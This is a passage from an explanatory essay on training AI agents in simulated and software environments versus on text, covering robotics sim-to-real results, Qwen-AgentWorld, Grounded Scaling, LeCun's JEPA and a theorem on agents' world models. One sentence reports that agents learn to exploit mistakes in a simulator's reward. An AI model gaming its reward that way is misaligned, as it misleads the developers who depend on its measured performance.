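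Using a slightly modified robot model, the researchers followed the demonstrations with reinforcement learning in a simulator where nothing was varied, and average real-world success rose from 5.6 to 33.4 per cent. Varying the scenes during this training raised it to 42.8 per cent. Skills learned in a simulator too slow for this much training would have to transfer much better to compensate.

Other teams have also had success with variety. *MolmoB0T* (2026) trained robots on 1.7 million simulated demonstrations in procedurally generated scenes, and the robots then handled unfamiliar real objects without any real training data. The paper attributes this to the scale and diversity of the data. In *RFW-A* (2026), all policies learned from the same number of simulated demonstrations, 500 per task, but they did better on real objects with moving parts when the simulated objects had been both adapted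 to the real ones and varied. Matching simulated objects to real ones and varying them therefore work together, at least when the variations stay close to what the robot will meet.

### Which realism paid off

Walking is the clearest success for simulated physics. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of concepts and techniques, reports that legged robots now routinely walk in the real world after training only in simulation. Their developers randomise the physics and use motor models learned from data. Handling objects typically still requires some real data, although MolmoB0T is an exception. Another survey with the same main title, *Physical AI* (2026), explains that friction matters greatly for tasks with a lot of contact but less for movement through free space. With a fixed amount of computing power, more detailed physics also means fewer and less varied training examples.

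| Task | Realism that helped | Detail that added little or did harm |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a given point | Measured errors in the robot's movement | Inaccurate leg physics |
| Finding things in buildings | Natural layouts and objects, scans of similar places | Thousands more houses from the same stock of parts |
| Steering a humanoid that can fall | Walking physics that matches its controller | None tested |
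| Placing and stacking objects | Moderately realistic images, roughly correct physics | The highest image quality |
| Gripping soft or slippery things | Accurate contact physics | None tested |

A developer with one robot and one task can make a simulation realistic only where the task requires it. A single virtual world for training human-level AI would need realistic buildings for some skills and accurate contact physics for others, and the slowest part of the simulation could limit how much the agent practices everything else. Training different skills in different simulators avoids this slowdown, but someone then has to combine the skills, which was also a problem with MIT's micro-worlds.

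## What progress through language and software shows

Developers first trained the most capable AI systems of 2026 on text, code and images, and added practice at tasks later, rather than starting with physical skills such as walking or finding objects. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues against this approach in his lecture slides, *World Models* (2026), but grants that AI can write code, pass the bar exam and win at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Smaller models have also improved a lot. In the Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model with 35 billion parameters repaired about 64 per cent of the real software faults in SWE-Bench Verified and completed a third of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which require operating a computer through typed commands.

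These results challenge an assumption that Kiela and colleagues shared with Shah, that broad ability had to come from experience in a rich virtual world. Kiela and colleagues hoped such worlds would give machines an understanding of language, and Shah doubted Clune's plan because a rich enough world would be so hard to simulate. Language models instead acquired a good deal of broad ability from text that people had written.

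### What human text already contains

GPT-3 (2020) learned by predicting the next piece of text in documents, mostly from the internet. Shah had expected human-level AI to take longer than many of his colleagues did, largely because he found the hard paths hypothesis plausible. GPT-3's generality made him think that designing the environment might not be too hard, and he came to expect human-level AI sooner. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence in that direction.

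A commenter on Ngo's essay suggested why text might work so well. Language is hard to evolve because a speaker gains little from putting complicated ideas into sounds that nobody can interpret, and a listener gains little from trying to interpret sounds that carry no such ideas. Similarly, the abilities that a technological society rewards bring little benefit before that society exists. These two obstacles may be why evolution took so long. An AI trained on human text starts with a finished language and the records of a technological society. Ngo liked the point and added it to his essay.

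*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) describes a similar argument about meaning. People have already connected words, equations and diagrams to the physical world, so a language model can use them without repeating the experience that produced them. For example, it can learn the law of falling bodies without dropping anything.

Ngo still thought that progress from training on text alone might level off before models learned to reason, which GPT-3 arguably could not do. He suggested marking which passages were examples of good reasoning. Developers later made much of their progress instead by having models practise tasks with answers that a program can check. Barber and Denain quote Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, as writing that models trained on many such tasks spontaneously develop strategies that look like reasoning. Ngo was therefore right that the training task would matter,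 although text had supplied far more of the groundwork than he first expected.

### Why Universe came too early

Karpathy had worked on an earlier attempt to train agents on realistic tasks. For OpenAI's Universe project, he worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that he had never seen how games would lead to AGI. He wanted an agent that could do something like an accountant's work. He now calls the years researchers spent on reinforcement learning in games "a misstep", but he thinks his own project was also a mistake because it came "way too early".

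The agent started with no knowledge of web pages, so it pressed keys and clicked more or less at random and almost never earned a reward. Suppose a form takes ten correct actions and the agent has 20 options at each step. Random choices would succeed once in 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, attempts. An agent that can read the labels and chooses correctly nine times out of ten would succeed in 35 per cent of attempts, which is often enough for reinforcement learning to improve it.

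Karpathy concludes that the language model has to come first. Developers now start from a language model when they train computer-using agents, and Google DeepMind did the same for games with SIMA 2. Universe's tasks were more realistic, but that made learning harder for an agent starting from scratch. The same kind of task became useful once agents could interpret what was on the screen.

Karpathy describes training on internet text as "crappy evolution", a practical substitute for evolution itself, which nobody knows how to rerun. The training gives a model knowledge and general skills, such as picking up a pattern from a few examples. He suspects that the knowledge can hold agents back, because they rely on it and do badly when a problem is unlike anything on the internet. If so, practice in unfamiliar virtual worlds could still teach agents something that more text would not.

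### Virtual worlds made of software

Environments have since come back into wide use, though most have no simulated scenery. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into eight groups. Two are games and simulated bodies, and the others include code, software tools, graphical interfaces and research on the web. The agent acts by writing text, clicking or calling a program, and the environment returns a file, an error message or a new page.

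Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year, twenty times the estimate for building Minecraft. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of replica websites to train ChatGPT Agent. At about $20,000 each, a few hundred would cost several million dollars, and OpenAI can reuse them for later models.

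A developer who wants an agent to learn typed commands can give it an actual Linux computer, so there is no physics to approximate and little difference between training and real use. Copying a workplace is harder, because real offices are full of old messages, half-finished projects and conflicting records. Scale AI's *RL Environments*, a sales page, offers a replica of a mobile game studio with 51 employees and an operating history from 2023 to 2026. Some tasks there take more than 500 calls to software tools. The company also sells copies of businesses such as an accounting firm and a mortgage broker. It reports that training in these copies raised a model's score by 13 percentage points on one test of office software and 3 on another. It gives no comparison with a less detailed office, so it is unclear how much the detail contributed.

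Researchers have few ways to find out whether more realistic virtual worlds make the research harder or easier. Li and colleagues write that researchers have established methods for checking whether an environment responds correctly, but have done much less work on measuring its fidelity, complexity or diversity.

### A language model as the simulator

The Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba trained a language model to imitate software environments instead of running them. It works like Genie, but with text instead of pictures, and starts from a written description of the environment. If an agent types a command to list the files in a folder, the model writes a plausible list. The team used more than ten million recorded interactions from seven kinds of environment: software tools, web search, typed commands, programming, Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers.

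To test the simulator, the team compared its predictions with real responses and had another model grade them for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. Realism here means behaving as the real system does, with plausible values and the usual style. File contents must match exactly, but an invented process number is acceptable if it looks like a real one. Even the best version was far from a perfect copy, scoring 58.7 out of 100 on average, slightly above GPT-5.4's 58.3, and only 37.8 on web search.

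The team then trained agents with the simulator and tested them in real software. In one experiment, the team instructed the simulator to create difficulties, for instance by returning occasional errors, splitting an answer over several pages, or completing only part of a batch of jobs.

| Training of the 35-billion-parameter agent | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|
| No simulated practice | 32.4 | 21.5 |
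| Simulated practice without the instructions | 31.5 | 24.6 |
| Simulated practice with the instructions | 36.1 | 33.8 |

Ordinary simulated practice did little or nothing, while practice with targeted disturbances helped on both tests. However, the simulator's instructions for the disturbances also described the state the software should be in when the task was complete. The team attributes the poor result without these instructions to a lack of such information. The improvement may therefore come partly from this added information.

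The comparison with real training was on web search. The team built 1,000 fictional worlds, each based on a database of 300 to 500 rows of invented facts, such as a ranking of smartphones sold in 2029. The agent could not answer from memory, so it had to search. The team also instructed the simulator to write search results that hinted at the answer without giving it, so the agent had to open the pages.

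The Qwen Team tested the agents on WideSearch, which asks for complete tables of real information from the web. The score combines how many of the correct entries an agent finds with how many of its entries are correct. Over the first 60 training steps, the agent trained in fictional worlds reached 50.3 and one trained with a live search engine reached 45.6, compared with 34.0 for the untrained agent. The agent trained in fictional worlds also went from opening 2.5 pages per task to 4, while the one trained with live search dropped to 1.5 because real search results often contained enough information to manage without opening more pages.

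So the less realistic world gave better training, at least for this test, which rewards thorough reading. The comparison covers only one kind of task, one smaller model and brief training. A larger model also improved in the fictional worlds, but only from 70.1 to 74.0, and the team did not report training it with a live search engine.

Another experiment suggests that fidelity helps. The team generated 4,000 environments resembling OpenClaw, a program through which agents handle email, files and calendars. Practice in these environments, run by a model trained as a simulator, raised an agent's scores from 65.4 to 69.7 on one test and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. When a general-purpose model without that training ran them, the scores were 66.7 and 47.8. A simulator apparently has to be accurate about how software behaves, even if it invents facts and makes certain problems more common than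 they really are.

### What designers fail to anticipate

Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, also from Alibaba, argue that such practice can complement experience of real systems but cannot replace it. They give three reasons:

- A simulator can generate only situations that its physics engine and stock of objects allow for. Real markets keep producing failures, combinations and dishonest tactics that no designer foresaw. Ding and Wang call this limit an ontology cap.
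- Success in a simulator is success by the simulator's own rules, and developers discover any mismatch only in costly real trials.
- Someone has to specify the reward in a simulator, and agents learn to exploit mistakes in it. In a real purchase, a developer can observe whether the payment cleared and the goods arrived.

A learned simulator partly avoids the first problem. Nobody had to program each response in Qwen-AgentWorld, because the model learned from millions of recordings and can combine what it learned in new ways. But the team had to think of the disturbances that helped its agents and request them. The simulator would still lack any fault that wasn't in the recordings and that no designer thought of.

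Ding and Wang want agents to learn and work in commercial systems that give stable, checkable answers. If each step of a task succeeds with probability δ, independently of the others, then all k steps succeed with probability

P = δᵏ

A purchase with six steps, each 90 per cent reliable, therefore succeeds 53 per cent of the time. Ding and Wang propose making the systems more reliable, while the Qwen Team trained agents to cope with unreliable ones. The two approaches are compatible, since an agent that retries after an error effectively raises δ, although retries take time and money.

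*Grounded Scaling* is a position paper. Its main prediction is that real commercial environments will beat pure simulation, but the experiments it proposes to test this have not yet been run. Ding and Wang acknowledge that their evidence is strongest for business purchasing, which is Alibaba's line of work. In the one direct comparison so far, on web search, the simulated environment did better.

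### LeCun's case against text

LeCun thinks that pursuing language models leads away from human-level AI. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports that at a conference in July 2026 he called them "completely useless, essentially" for video and industrial sensor data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, but no car can yet drive itself everywhere, and no robot can clear a dinner table as a ten-year-old can. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he says language models succeed at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, unlike most of the real world.

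He supports this with a calculation in his slides. A large language model trains on about 3 × 10¹³ tokens, or pieces of words, of three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second:

Text: 3 × 10¹³ × 3 = 9 × 10¹³ bytes

Child: 16,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

The model has received text that would take a person 400,000 years to read, but the child has received slightly more data through the eyes alone. LeCun concludes that human-level AI requires data from the real world.

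The totals are a weak guide to how much anyone learns from the data. Much of what a child sees in one second repeats the second before, whereas people wrote the text to convey something. People blind from birth receive almost none of this visual data and still develop normal intelligence, though they have touch and hearing. If only volume mattered, virtual worlds could easily supply it. SPEAR draws about 150 million pixels a second, or 450 million bytes uncompressed, and would match the child's total in three days.

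LeCun's examples of what machines cannot do are stronger evidence. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, also finds systematic errors in basic physical reasoning and attributes them to a lack of experience of the physical world. However, it notes that there is still little research on these failures.

None of this makes LeCun a supporter of realistic virtual worlds. His slides say that world models should not be simulators, digital copies of real things or video generators, and they advise researchers to use reinforcement learning only when planning fails. He objects that a video generator has to predict every detail, including details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. His alternative, called JEPA, predicts a summary of the scene:

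sₜ = Enc(xₜ)

ŝₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ)

An encoder, Enc, turns the current picture xₜ into a list of numbers sₜ. A predictor, Pred, then estimates the next list from this one and the action aₜ. Training brings the estimate close to the list the encoder produces from the actual next picture. Prediction would be trivial if the encoder gave every picture the same list, so developers add methods that force it to keep information. To plan, the system searches for the actions whose predicted outcome is closest to its goal. One such model, V-JEPA 2, learned from a million hours of ordinary video.

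LeCun has a stake in this alternative. He left Meta to found AMI Labs, which is developing it with a reported $1 billion in early funding (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind concludes that AI needs virtual worlds. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) summarises his argument that language models lack the creative leaps of great scientists. The standard example of such a leap is Einstein, who got a new idea about gravity by imagining himself standing in a lift. Zahavy wants AI to develop physical intuition in simulations before it derives formulas or writes code.

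*Abduction Without a Body?* (2026) accepts that physical experience helped people create scientific concepts, but disputes that a thinker must have a body when forming a new hypothesis. A scientist can sometimes compare diagrams and discover that two separate theories have the same structure. This exception covers only some discoveries, and a researcher who defends it, cited in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, allows that most new scientific hypotheses may still depend on perception and action.

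### What a general agent must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result that might seem to settle the question in favour of virtual worlds. Zhu notes that "world model" has several meanings. Here it means a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the world to another, not a video generator or a JEPA.

The proof concerns agents that can pursue many goals, each made up of a sequence of up to n steps. An agent counts as competent if, for every such goal,

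P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(success of the best possible agent)

where δ is now its permitted failure rate. Richens and colleagues show that anyone who can observe such an agent's choices can work out the probabilities that govern its world. If P is the true probability of some outcome and P̂ is the estimate recovered from the agent, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method is to offer the agent choices. Suppose a button works some unknown fraction of the time. An observer lets the agent choose between two goals, making the button work at most 30 times in 100 presses or making it work more than 30 times, then repeats the offer with other numbers in place of 30. A competent agent chooses the likelier goal, so the number at which it switches shows roughly how often the button works. If the true probability is one half and the agent's failure rate is 10 per cent, goals of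 51 steps let the observer estimate the probability to within about 11 percentage points, and goals of 5,001 steps to within about one.

An agent that chooses each action only for its immediate result need not contain such a model. The proof also assumes a finite, fully observable world with fixed rules, though *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partly hidden worlds. The proof shows only that the information is present in the agent's behaviour, and the agent may not use it to plan.

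The theorem applies whether the agent learned from a simulator, recordings, text or real experience, so it does not imply that developers must train agents in a virtual world. In Richens and colleagues' experiment, agents learned from records of random actions in an artificial world with 20 states and five possible actions. The model the researchers recovered became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals.

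The Qwen-AgentWorld team found a related effect when it trained a language model only to predict how software would respond, without letting it act. The model's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 33.3 to 39.6 per cent, and its score on a test of calling software functions, which the training had not covered, rose from 62.3 to 71.3. Learning how an environment behaves evidently helps an agent act in it, and a developer can teach an agent this from recordings.

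The result also implies a limit on what a virtual world can provide. A competent agent's internal model describes the world in which the agent is competent, so mastering Minecraft guarantees accurate knowledge of Minecraft but not of kitchens. Richens and colleagues add that adapting to a changed world takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. They conclude that training a general agent for the real world is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of that world. Developers who avoid simulators therefore don't have to build a virtual world, but their agents still have to learn how the real one behaves.

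Richens and colleagues also suggest that simple either-or tasks could be enough to make an agent learn such a model, without the social life or scarce food that some theories of human evolution emphasise. That would make Ngo's list of ingredients less discouraging. But the proof assumes an agent that already succeeds at these tasks, and Ngo questioned whether training would ever produce one.
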